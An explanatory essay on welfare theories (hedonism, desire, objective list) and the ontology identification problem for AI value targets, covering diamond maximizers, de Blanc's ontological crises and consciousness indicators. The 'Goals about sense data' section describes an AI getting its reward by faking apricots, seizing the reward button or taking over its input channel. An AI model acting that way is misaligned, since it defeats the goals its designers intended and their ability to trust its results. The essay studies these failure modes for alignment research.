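# What an AI must recognize in the world to pursue pleasure, preference satisfaction or objective goods

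## Three theories of welfare and the problem of finding their objects in a world model

Welfare, or well-being, is what is good for someone in itself rather than for its effects. In the examples from *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* (Heathwood 2020), clean water makes people better off and house fires make them worse off, but only through other things they cause. The philosophical question is what those other things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives pleasure and friendship as examples.

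An AI designed to make lives go better predicts the consequences of its actions using an internal representation of the world, called its world model. It can promote welfare only if it can locate welfare in that model. An AI's value target is the feature of the world that its designers want it to promote. What the AI must recognize depends on which theory of welfare its designers started from, and philosophers do not agree on one.

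### Parfit's division

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, sorted theories of welfare into three kinds: hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list. Heathwood calls this the orthodox division. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* also treats it as standard, but only to argue for a more expansive taxonomy.

According to hedonism, what is best for someone is whatever would make her life happiest. Some hedonists reach this view by imagining a person who has knowledge, reasons well and is aware of beautiful things, but who enjoys none of it and has no wish for it to continue. They judge that these states do the person no good, and conclude that all the value of such states comes from liking them. Parfit objects that this inference assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge without enjoyment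 and enjoyment without a worthwhile object might each be worth nothing, even if the two together are worth a good deal.

Parfit also doubts that pleasures share a felt quality. Quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy do not feel alike. He thinks they are all pleasures because people want these experiences while they have them. This theory, which he calls Preference-Hedonism, still counts only what a person could notice by introspection. A hedonic target, then, consists of pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience.

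On desire theories, a person's welfare can depend on more than her experiences. Her life goes best when it best fulfils her desires, and a desire is fulfilled when what she wants is actually the case. Heathwood stresses that she doesn't have to feel fulfilled. The main reason for dropping the restriction to experience is a case like that of a man who strongly wants other people not to deceive him, but is deceived and never learns of it. His states of mind are the same as if everyone had been honest, so Preference-Hedonism implies that nothing has gone wrong for him, while Parfit's desire theorist holds that something has. To be plausible, the theory needs a limit on which desires count. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, wanting the stranger to recover, and never hearing that the stranger did. It would be odd to conclude that the recovery made Parfit's own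 life better, so he discusses a version, the Success Theory, that counts only a person's desires about her own life. An AI built on a desire theory has a preference target, which means it aims to satisfy agents' preferences whether or not they notice.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people regardless of whether they want them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes knowledge, moral goodness, using reason, being a good parent, developing one's abilities and appreciating true beauty. The bads include betrayal, manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. The case for such a list rests partly on strange preferences. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns, and adds that this man knows he could achieve great and useful results in applied mathematics. On the Success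 Theory, counting grass could be better for him, which many people find hard to accept.

Desire theorists and objective-list theorists also disagree about whether things are good for people because people want them. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* reports the general objection that people desire friendship because it is valuable, so desire theorists have the explanation backwards. Parfit uses deception as an example. The Success Theorist holds that deception is bad for someone because she does not want it, whereas the list theorist holds that its badness for her is the reason she does not want it. An objective-list target consists of several goods such as friendship, which the AI is to promote whether or not people want or enjoy them.

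### The experience machine and a one-sided friendship

The best-known thought experiment for distinguishing these theories comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. In it, neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain so that she feels as if she is writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached. She can choose her experiences from a large library, two years at a time, and once inside she will not know that she is there. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life, and expects most people to refuse. He offers three reasons: people want to do things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

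If the refusal is sound, hedonism is false, since the machine supplies whatever experience a person could wish for. The case is less helpful in deciding between the other two kinds of theory. A desire theorist can point out that the person in the tank wanted to write a novel and has not written one. Nozick rejected this reading when he wrote about the machine again in 1989. He thought that connection to reality matters whether or not anyone desires it, and that people desire it because it matters.

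In the same later passage, he imagined a more ordinary case, in which a person's critics and friends only pretend to admire his work, his apparently faithful partner has affairs and his apparently loving children detest him. The person is happy and never finds out, but few parents would wish that life on a child.

A milder example is enough for most purposes. Ruth has a close friend, Dana, who keeps her secrets, visits when she is ill, remembers what she said last month, and will keep doing so for as long as they both live. But Dana does not care about Ruth. She acts from habit and because she wants to think of herself as decent, and she lets Ruth believe that she cares. Ruth is happy in the friendship and never has reason to doubt it.

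For a hedonist, Ruth's life is just as good for her as it would have been if Dana had been fond of her, because the warmth and enjoyment she feels are real and count in full.

For a desire theorist, Ruth's welfare depends on whether she gets what she wants. She presumably wants company and help, and she gets both. She presumably also wants Dana to care about her. That desire is about her own life, so it meets Parfit's restriction, and it is unfulfilled even though Ruth is sure that Dana cares. If she had wanted only a dependable companion, a desire theorist would find nothing missing.

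A list theorist who counts friendship or mutual love as a good finds it missing in either case, and if the list of bads includes deception, Ruth's life contains a bad as well. At the end of his appendix, Parfit sketches a composite view on which it is good for people to have such things as mutual love and knowledge while strongly wanting them. On that view Ruth meets only one of the two conditions, because she wants mutual love but doesn't have it.

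Ruth's case is harder for an AI than Nozick's. His pretenders snicker behind the man's back and his partner sneaks out, so a detective could discover the truth. Dana leaves no such evidence. A system that recorded only her conduct and Ruth's moods would have the same record whether or not Dana cared, but given what Ruth wants, two of the three theories require the system to tell these situations apart.

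### Diamonds as a simpler target

The kinds of things and properties a world model contains make up its ontology. These might be atoms with positions, rooms and people, or only large arrays of numbers. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which uses "ontology" for the model as a whole, points out that a programmer can give an AI a goal by writing a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each possible state, higher for better), but she has to understand the AI's ontology to do so. She normally will if she designed it, but an AI that has learned its ontology from experience may have one that nobody can read. An AI that can never revise its ontology, however, will not be very powerful.

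Finding what a target refers to, inside a world model whose ontology the designers did not fix, is the problem of ontology identification. Its standard illustration leaves welfare out altogether. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked for a program that, run on an unphysically large computer, would create about as much diamond as an agent physically could. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the founders of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. He picked diamond because physics seems to define it crisply:

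- A carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons and any number of neutrons, held together by the strong force.
- The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms with covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms.
- The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in that condition, where each atom's time runs along its own path through spacetime.

With a target like that, no one can blame failure on the vagueness or complexity of human values. Yudkowsky removed further difficulties in what he called the unreflective version, where the computer is separate from the physics it reasons about and the agent never has to deal with others that can predict it. He thought the remaining problem was mostly ontology identification, which is still unsolved in his account.

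Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website where Yudkowsky and others wrote about alignment, splits the remaining difficulty in two.

The first part, unknown substrate, is that the designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. If they define carbon as an atom with six protons in its nucleus, they also have to define a proton. If they define protons in terms of quarks, quarks may themselves be made of something physicists have not found. A definition that tries to reach the lowest level of physics may therefore be wrong, yet it seems that designers should be able to point an AI at carbon without knowing what that level is.

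The second part, unknown representation, would remain even if physics were complete. The designers may know exactly what a diamond is and still not know where the AI's model represents diamonds. Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Each of AIXI's hypotheses about its environment is a computer program that takes in the agent's actions and outputs predictions of its sensory inputs and rewards. If AIXI has a webcam, its designers can interpret the predicted webcam bits, because those must match the format of the real ones, but they can't interpret anything else. The best-predicting program may contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but there is no general rule for counting diamonds from an arbitrary program's internal workings.

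For realistic AI systems, the second difficulty should arise first. An AI is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, which changes where in its model they are encoded, well before it overturns the physics of carbon.

### The agent that can believe only in atoms

An obvious remedy is to choose a fixed representation in advance. Arbital examines what would happen if someone did this with the physics of about 1900, before physicists discovered the nucleus.

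Suppose every hypothesis the agent can entertain is a simulated universe of indivisible atoms. Each atom carries a type number, with 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms to which it has bonds. Counting diamond is then trivial: count the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. The designers also supply a fixed rule that translates events in a simulated universe, such as light falling on the webcam, into sensory data. The agent starts with a probability for each universe and adjusts it as data come in. To score an action it adds up, over all hypotheses,

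(probability of the hypothesis) × (diamond that the hypothesis predicts if the agent takes the action)

and it takes the action with the highest total.

In the real universe, atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics, so none of this agent's hypotheses describes it directly. This makes no difference at first, because the designers made sure that the simulated physics fits everything they had observed. Then the webcam picks up results from nuclear and quantum experiments, which the straightforward atomic hypotheses predict badly. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, and carry on. Attaching an old target to new terms in this way is called rebinding. This agent isn't designed to do it and can only shift probability among the hypotheses it has.

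Some of those hypotheses do fit the data. An atomic universe can contain an arbitrarily large computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. A human physicist would find this silly, but it is the simplest permitted hypothesis that explains the data, so it receives most of the probability.

The counting rule, applied as written, then counts the type-6 objects in the outer universe, which houses the giant computer. On this hypothesis, the diamonds in our mines and jewellers' shops are patterns in a simulation and not type-6 objects, so the rule does not count them. The agent therefore acts to increase the amount of diamond in a universe that does not exist. Arbital does not guess what that behaviour would look like.

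Being able to believe in quantum mechanics would not make the agent safe if its counting rule stayed the same. Suppose an agent gives quantum universes a probability of 99.9999 percent, but its rule returns zero for all of them because it finds no type-6 objects there. One available action would fill the real world with diamond, which adds nothing to the total. Another would do nothing in the real world but, on the remaining one-in-a-million hypothesis, would add a single diamond-bonded atom to the outer universe. The agent chooses the second action, because a hypothesis that scores every action equally doesn't affect the choice, no matter how probable it is. This is why Arbital can treat an agent that refuses to believe in universes made of quarks as equivalent to one that is indifferent to what happens in them. Both behave the same way. The agent cares only about diamonds made of fundamental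 carbon, so it acts on the hypotheses that still contain some, however improbable they are.

This is a thought experiment, and no one has proposed building such a machine. A commenter beneath the Arbital article argues that the difficulty comes largely from the toy problem, which leads people to write a model of the world by hand and say which part is diamond. Nearly everyone agrees that this approach is a dead end. The commenter suggests that an AI that had learned a concept from its perceptions would probably revise its beliefs about what the concept refers to along with its beliefs about physics, but grants that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the outside world. The objection seems fair against hand-written definitions, but it leaves open how reliable learned definitions would be.

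### Goals about sense data

An agent can avoid this difficulty if its goal is defined only over its inputs. De Blanc observed that the set of possible input sequences is the one part of an agent's ontology that stays the same whenever its theory of the world changes. A goal defined only over inputs therefore keeps its meaning. AIXI has such a goal, since it maximizes the signal on its reward channel.

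De Blanc found this unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. An agent whose goal is to get webcam pictures of diamonds can arrange for something to seize the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds. Arbital's *Environmental goals* explains the problem with an example in which the designers want an apricot on a plate, and a human presses a reward button when she sees one. Let E be the presence of a real apricot on the plate, and R the reward. E is a latent variable, which means that the AI can infer it but does not observe it. While the AI's range of action is small, it can obtain R only by bringing about E, and the goal looks correct. As the range grows, R becomes available without E. The AI can make fake apricots that fool the observer, take control of the button, change how a press of the button registers as an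 input, or take over the input channel itself. If any of these is easier than finding a real apricot, an agent that maximizes R will do that instead.

The designers therefore need a goal about the causes of the sense data, so they again face the problem of finding those causes in the model. Teaching the AI by example instead of by definition does not solve this problem. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* uses the example of a strawberry on a pedestal, where "whatever makes the person press the button" fits the labelled examples at least as well as "strawberry".

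Dana is like the plastic apricot, because she provides evidence of friendship without the affection. She would satisfy the goal of an AI that aimed to receive such evidence, and producing more people like her might be easier for it than bringing about affection. A hedonic target has the same problem, even though it concerns experience. The inputs in de Blanc's proposal are the AI's own, and Ruth's happiness is not among them. A camera pointed at her face records smiles, but her happiness is a latent variable, just as the apricot is.

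People face a version of this problem too. Arbital gives the example of someone who reads Democritus, learns that there are only atoms and the void, and wonders what room that leaves for love or persons. Human desires evolved to attach to a built-in representation of other people, and they do not automatically attach to a description in terms of particles. Welfare therefore presents both of the difficulties that diamond does, and it also lacks an agreed definition.

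A hedonic target replaces diamond with conscious experience and its pleasantness, so the AI has to find Ruth's enjoyment itself in whatever its model contains. A preference target replaces diamond with an agent's attitudes and the states of affairs they are about, so the AI has to find both Ruth's wish that Dana care about her and the fact that Dana does not. An objective-list target replaces diamond with goods such as friendship and knowledge, so the AI has to find out whether Ruth and Dana are friends, regardless of what Ruth wants or feels.

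## How a change of ontology can break a target

Even if designers find the right object in an AI's world model and make it the AI's target, the model keeps changing as the AI learns, and the target may later refer to something else or to nothing. A change in the kinds of things a world model contains is called an ontological shift. De Blanc called the agent's situation after such a shift an ontological crisis, because the agent must settle what its goal means in the new model before it can make plans.

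His example is an agent that uses classical physics to model the world and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. Then the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms have no sharp boundaries and may not appear at all. The region is as warm as before, but the agent can't apply its scoring rule, which relies on atoms as the classical model described them.

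### Five kinds of shift

The mildest kind is reduction, in which a thing turns out to consist of more basic things. The discovery that carbon atoms consist of nuclei and electrons did not change how much carbon there was in the world. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of an imaginary species that values warmth in the outside world for its own sake. When its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, members of the species might despair, believing that nothing is really warm. The article replies that hot water is still hot, since heat is the motion of particles. Denying this would be like denying that people wear socks because socks are only woven threads. Heat is an easy case because anyone can picture fast particles shaking an ice cube apart. The article acknowledges that the gap between mind and brain is wider.

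A category can also split when it turns out to cover several kinds of thing. Carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight, but an agent whose model contains no neutrons cannot have a rule about how many to allow. Once it learns about them, it finds that carbon-14 is heavier but forms the same chemical bonds, and it has to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Yudkowsky knew about isotopes, so he could settle this in advance by allowing any number of neutrons, but a designer in 1900 would not have known to add that clause.

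In an elimination, nothing in the new model corresponds to the old term. Chemists in the eighteenth century explained burning as the release of a substance they called phlogiston, and modern chemistry contains no such substance. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to make people more compassionate and to raise church attendance. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that they have no souls. Tegmark asks what the AI would do next and leaves the question open.

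*Rescuing the utility function* considers a parallel human case, in which someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wants stops believing in God. It describes three possible responses. She can mourn the loss and value nothing. She can look for the nearest thing to a god and defer to that. Or she can go back to the moral feelings she had before she adopted the theory and apply them to the world as she now understands it. The article favours the third response, though it grants that a simple agent settled in any of the three positions would not want to leave it. Tegmark's AI lacks the third option if its designers gave it only the explicit goal about souls, because it has no earlier feelings to return to. Instead of stopping, it might act on the tiny probability that souls exist after all, like the atoms-only agent.

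Tegmark thinks that any goal phrased in terms of our present understanding could become undefined in the same way. He says that the only goals people can now program that are guaranteed to stay well-defined are those stated purely in physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy or entropy, though we have no reason to think these goals desirable. De Blanc's temperature example casts doubt on the guarantee, because its goal was about the motion of atoms and still needed translating when the physics changed.

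A change of medium keeps the same structure but puts it in a different material. Suppose an AI must preserve a novel, and its model represents novels as bound paper. It then finds the same text in a computer file. This reveals nothing new about the paper copies, but the AI now has to decide whether its target was the paper or the sequence of words. Most readers would say it was the words, but a collector of first editions would disagree.

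The last kind of shift requires no new science. The AI replaces its representation of what it already knows with a better one. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that a realistic AI would have a map with several levels, and would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. It might merge or divide these levels whenever that reduced the computation needed for prediction. A target defined in terms of the old levels could then fail the way a small office program can. If the program adds up the sixth column of a file and someone inserts a new column at the front, it totals the wrong column without giving an error message. Such changes to an AI's representation are likely to come before any new physics, and no published discovery would warn the designers.

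### Pärnpuu's division

In his philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that researchers had been treating several problems of very different difficulty as one. He separates changes in granularity, where the model describes the same environment in more or less detail, from changes in context, where the level of detail stays the same.

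The easiest cases of granularity are those with a bridge law, a statement that links a term of one theory to a term of another, as in the molecular theory of heat. Cases of multiple realizability are harder, because a single higher-level kind has several lower-level bases. Different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes, so no single law links "blue eyes" to a stretch of DNA. Pärnpuu considers incommensurability, an idea he takes from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, the hardest case. Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict the motions of the planets well, but "mass" has different content in each, and no logical rule converts one concept into the other. More data would not help, since both theories fit much the same data. He concludes that the AI would need some understanding of the theories themselves.

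Context can be environmental or social. An AI that promotes economic growth by running errands in a city might learn astronomy and find that driving one person to work has no detectable effect on the universe. The errands are still just as useful to the city, so the designers would want the AI to ignore the larger setting. In a social example, a medical AI that defines human beings in purely biological terms has to operate on a patient with a computer chip in her brain and artificial limbs.

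Pärnpuu's scheme overlaps with the five kinds of shift but differs at several points. He would classify carbon and its nucleus as a simple reduction, and the novel on paper and on disk as multiple realizability. But in discussing multiple realizability, he assumes that the different cases belong together and that the AI's job is to recognize this. When carbon splits into isotopes, it is an open question whether the isotopes belong together.

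He places elimination outside his main division, among what he calls warrantless goals. His example is a medieval machine that tries to end disease by killing witches. He blames such cases on a faulty original design, but grants that someone could see them as another ontology problem. He gives no separate class to a change of representation without new science, because he treats the difficulty of locating a category inside an opaque system as background to all the other problems. But his social context covers a case that the five kinds omit, in which people change what they mean by a word while the AI's inventory of the world stays the same.

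Incommensurability falls somewhere between reduction and elimination. Modern physics has two quantities, rest mass and relativistic mass, that each keep some properties of Newton's mass. An AI with a target stated in terms of Newton's mass would have two partial successors to choose from.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc published a candidate formula for rebinding in 2011, although it covers only a narrow class of models. Arbital's later claim that nobody has even a candidate is therefore too strong.

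He works with what he calls finite state models. Such a model has a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Two sets of tables describe the whole model:

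- For each action *a*, a matrix Tᵃ gives the probability of every next state. Each column belongs to one starting state.
- A matrix A gives the probability of every sensor reading. Each column belongs to one current state.

Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The agent's possible actions and sensor readings are the same in both, because its body determines which ones are possible. The designers gave the agent a utility function U that scores the states of O₀, but it now needs scores for the states of O₁.

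De Blanc gets them by translating backwards. He looks for a map φ from the new model to the old one. The map is stochastic, which means that it assigns each new state *x* a set of probabilities over old states instead of a single old state. The utility of *x* is then

U(φ(x)) = sum over old states *y* of (probability that φ gives to *y*) × U(y)

If φ treats a new state as 70 percent like one old state and 30 percent like another, the new state's utility is 0.7 times the first old state's utility plus 0.3 times the second's.

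The result depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc requires that this choice use only the structure of the two models, not the labels on their states. φ should match the models exactly if they differ only in their labels, and nearly exactly if they are nearly identical. He expects the models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

To measure the match, he adds a second map, written φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new one. It need not be a true inverse of φ. Each model can then simulate the other. To predict what action *a* will do in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the old model's Tᵃ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about sensor readings.

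De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, it is

D(p ‖ q) = sum over outcomes *i* of p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) )

This is zero when the two agree, and it grows when *q* gives little probability to things that *p* makes likely. For matrices he adds up the divergences of the columns. He then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make the following total as small as possible:

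Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. His description in words gives terms with compatible sizes, A₀φ and A₁φ⁻¹.

### The corridor with an extra place

He tried the method on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four places. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. Its sensors report whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that place has utility 1 and the other three have utility 0.

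The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thought it should probably still go to the right end. One could argue, with some stretching, that it should stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it had believed. Any other answer seemed counterintuitive to him.

De Blanc found φ by hill climbing, a search that starts from a random map and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the total. Ten runs ended in several local optima, where no small change reduced the total further, and he took the best. This map matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one and divided the middle place almost evenly between the old second and third places. The last column below shows the same map applied to a goal he did not consider, in which each step to the right is worth one more point.

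| New place | Old place, according to φ | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right adds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The original goal comes through intact, and the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor.

De Blanc also observed that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is accurate for the old corridor, where the second and third places each return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85. It overstates the recovery for the new corridor, where the middle place returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. The loss does no harm here because the goal concerns an end of the corridor,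 which the agent's sensors and movements both distinguish from the other places.

### Objections and limits

Critics have worried that the new ontology may contain finer distinctions than the old utility function covered. Suppose an agent wants to be as far along a line as possible, and the line turns out to have a hundred positions instead of ten. If the map simply groups the new positions in tens, the last ten all get the same utility, and the agent has no reason to go to the very end. The proposed remedy is to give the agent preferences about utility functions, for instance that they be smooth or simple, and use these to fill in the gaps. One reply is that de Blanc's map is stochastic, so it can produce gradual changes, as in the last column of the table. This resolves the example but not the general problem, because somebody still has to choose what makes one way of filling in the gaps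 better than another.

An agent also probably would not have to search for φ often, because evidence for a new theory usually brings a translation with it. Special relativity, for example, put a limit on relative velocities and also gave the rule for combining them. This seems right about science, but it is less reassuring about changes of representation, where the AI may drop its old variables without producing any theory of how they relate to the new ones.

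Other doubts concern the idea of a utility function on states. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against what it calls "reductive utility", the view that an agent's beliefs range over possible physical configurations of the universe and its preferences assign a number to each. De Blanc's hidden states are far simpler than physical configurations, but his method also starts from a function that scores every state. An agent could instead have only expectations of how good things will be if particular events happen. It would then have no utility function on states, so a change in physics could not take away that function's domain.

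The matching can also fail when the models include something the agent cannot observe. Suppose both models include a coin in a sealed box, which the agent can turn over but never see. Matching heads with heads gives the same total as matching heads with tails, because φ has to ignore labels. An agent that wanted the coin to lie heads up could therefore want tails after the shift. Dana's affection for Ruth would be hidden in the same way from an agent that could observe only Dana's conduct.

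In Pärnpuu's altered version of the corridor, the agent sees a grid of four rows and four columns but can move only left and right along the second row. Then the top row gains a fifth place. The end of the agent's row is now no longer the rightmost place in the world, and the agent can reach only the end of its row. He says it is not obvious what would happen. De Blanc's procedure would presumably return some answer, but the transition matrices don't determine which place the designers had in mind.

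De Blanc called his proposal ad hoc and said that it could not be computed in practice for large ontologies. He left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and an agent whose sensors or motors change. He imagined that programmers would specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the utility function to all of them before switching the agent on. This helps only if the family includes the correct ontology. He also suggested finding out how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

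### When rebinding decides a moral question

According to *Rescuing the utility function*, people have a default rule that when X turns out to consist of Y, they should feel about Y as they felt about X. The article stresses that this is a recommendation about what to value, not a discovery about the world. An agent that learns about particles can stop caring about warmth or go on caring, and it is consistent either way, so an undecided agent cannot use consistency to choose. The article instead appeals to the intuition that it would be foolish to end up valuing nothing because the universe does not match how our minds first represented it.

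The rule works well for a clean reduction, but how to apply it is unclear when a category splits. If the imaginary species had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with the heat of a fire, it would find that only the fire's heat is particle motion. It could keep valuing both, or decide that the peppers' "heat" had never belonged in the category.

The stakes are much higher with persons. Arbital discusses what happens when we replace the idea of a whole human mind with a description of its parts. Chimpanzees have brains with an architecture similar to ours but smaller frontal cortexes. They can reason about means and ends and feel empathy, but they lack recursive language, the ability to build phrases inside phrases without limit. Even if everyone agrees on these facts, we still have to decide whether to care about a chimpanzee as we care about a person. Anyone who redefines "person"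 as a certain arrangement of neural parts and abilities makes that decision, perhaps without noticing, because the new definition either includes chimpanzees or leaves them out.

De Blanc's method would also produce an answer. If φ matched a chimpanzee half with "person" and half with "not a person", as it matched the middle of the corridor with two old places, the composed utility function would give the chimpanzee a value halfway between the two. That may be the right value, but the method would have reached it by comparing predictions about actions and sensor readings, and it is hard to see why those should determine how much a chimpanzee matters.

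Arbital suggests that researchers may need to separate the formal and moral parts of the problem. They could first ask how an agent should rebind "carbon" in a world where carbon-12 was the only isotope, and then how it should identify borderline cases and ask about them. The separation seems sensible, but someone has to answer the agent's questions. Pärnpuu points out that in several parts of the world a few centuries ago, the word "person" did not cover slaves, and that we would now regard a machine built on that usage as a disaster. He is no more comfortable with an AI that follows some idealized definition, because the result might be foreign to everyone.

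### Four tests for how badly a target breaks

The kind of shift does not by itself determine how much damage it does. Four questions help to compare one case with another:

1. Does the target's term still refer to anything in the new ontology?
2. If it does, how many candidate referents remain?
3. How different are the best outcomes under those candidates?
4. Could anyone notice a mistake and correct it?

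"Carbon" passes the first test after the discovery of the nucleus, but "soul" fails it in Tegmark's story. The second question may still arise when a term fails, because the designers can look for a substitute. They might replace souls with minds, or with the compassion the AI had been promoting, but the original goal doesn't determine which substitute to choose.

Having many candidates may not matter. One test is to score the best outcome under one candidate by the standard of another. If the score is close to the highest the other candidate allows, choosing the wrong one does little harm. An AI that counts carbon-14 as part of diamond and an AI that does not would both fill the world with ordinary diamond, since carbon-14 is rare and decays, so each outcome would score almost as high as possible by the other AI's standard. In De Blanc's corridor, the two plausible answers are one step apart,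 but the goal has no partial credit, so an agent that chooses the wrong one gets nothing. For chimpanzees, the choice could affect how an AI treats every member of the species.

A smaller error can be more dangerous than a larger one. Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who rates a utility function with a lot of added noise as more dangerous than one scrambled by the change of ontology, because people may be able to detect the scrambling. An AI that is unsure how to reinterpret its goal could ask its programmers, but Arbital notes that "programmer" is also a term in the AI's ontology. If the AI learned that programmers consist of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may be unable to identify them.

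## Recognizing conscious experience and its pleasantness

An AI with a hedonic target is meant to promote pleasant experience, so its world model must let it identify both phenomenal consciousness (what it is like to be in a state) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is). Its designers have no agreed starting point for this, whereas designers of a diamond maximizer would at least have one, because chemists could identify carbon reliably long before anyone knew that it had a nucleus.

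A simple hedonic target adds up

(valence of an experience) × (how long it lasts)

over all the experiences of all subjects. Valence is positive for pleasant experiences and negative for unpleasant ones, and it is further from zero the more intense they are. To compute this total, the AI has to decide which systems have experience, tell pleasant from unpleasant, measure intensity on one scale for everybody, and count the subjects. Mistakes in these tasks do different kinds of damage. An AI that wrongly credits thermostats with experience wastes resources on them. One that gets the sign of valence wrong produces agony and records it as bliss. A mistake about how many subjects a computer contains could multiply the total by a million.

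Most of this is easy in the case of Ruth, whose friend Dana only pretends to care about her. Ruth is human, there is one of her, and she can say that she is enjoying herself. Researchers have tried three ways of extending such judgements to systems that can't simply tell us.

### Calibration on human report

Doctors need a test for consciousness in brain-injured patients who cannot speak or move. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced one, the perturbational complexity index. A magnetic pulse through the skull stimulates a patch of cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response over the next fraction of a second. Software converts the recording into a table of ones and zeros that shows where and when activity rose above its usual level, then compresses the table much as a computer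 compresses a file. The index is the size of the compressed table, rescaled to run from about 0 to 1. The table compresses well if the response stays near the pulse, because most entries are then zeros, or if the same wave sweeps over the whole cortex, because the entries then repeat. A high score therefore requires a response that is both widespread and varied.

*Stratification of Unresponsive Patients by an Independently Validated Index of Brain Complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) set a cut-off using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. The conscious cases were people who were awake, or who had been unresponsive while dreaming or under ketamine but described an experience afterwards. The unconscious cases were people who reported nothing on waking from deep sleep or from other anaesthetics. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious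 cases without error.

The researchers then tested patients who could not communicate. The index detected 36 of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, whose behaviour shows faint but definite signs of awareness, and missed about 5 percent. Among 43 patients in a vegetative state, who show no such signs, 9 scored above the cut-off. These 9 may be false alarms or conscious people whom the bedside examination missed. Nobody can calculate an error rate for this group, because there is no independent way to know which of these patients are conscious.

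The method assumes that the people used to calibrate it can reliably report whether they had an experience, which could fail for someone who dreams vividly and forgets. It also assumes that complexity accompanies experience in new cases as it did in the calibration sample. That is reasonable for a patient whose brain resembles those in the sample, but there is no reason to apply the 0.31 cutoff to an octopus. For a computer chip, it isn't clear what would count as the pulse or the right time scale.

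Language models do report on whether they are conscious, but neither a yes nor a no is much evidence. A model that has learned from human writing will tend to claim consciousness because people do, as *The New AI Consciousness Paper* explains, and companies make their models deny it.

### Indicators drawn from theories

A different approach starts from theories of how consciousness works in the brain and looks elsewhere for the features they describe. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists fourteen such features, called indicator properties.

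Several indicators come from recurrent processing theory, on which a perception becomes conscious when later stages of processing feed back to earlier ones, and from global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when a limited-capacity hub broadcasts it to many specialized systems. Others come from higher-order theories, on which a state is conscious if the system also represents itself as being in that state. The group also used attention schema theory, which attributes our reports of experience to the brain's simplified model of its own attention, and predictive processing, which treats perception as the prediction of sensory input. The remaining indicators concern agency and having a body. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that the group judged that no AI system of the time was conscious but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that satisfied the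 indicators.

The group's working hypothesis was computational functionalism, the view that performing the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever performs it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* contrasts this with biological naturalism, the view that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate. If biological naturalism is true, a program could have all fourteen properties without being conscious.

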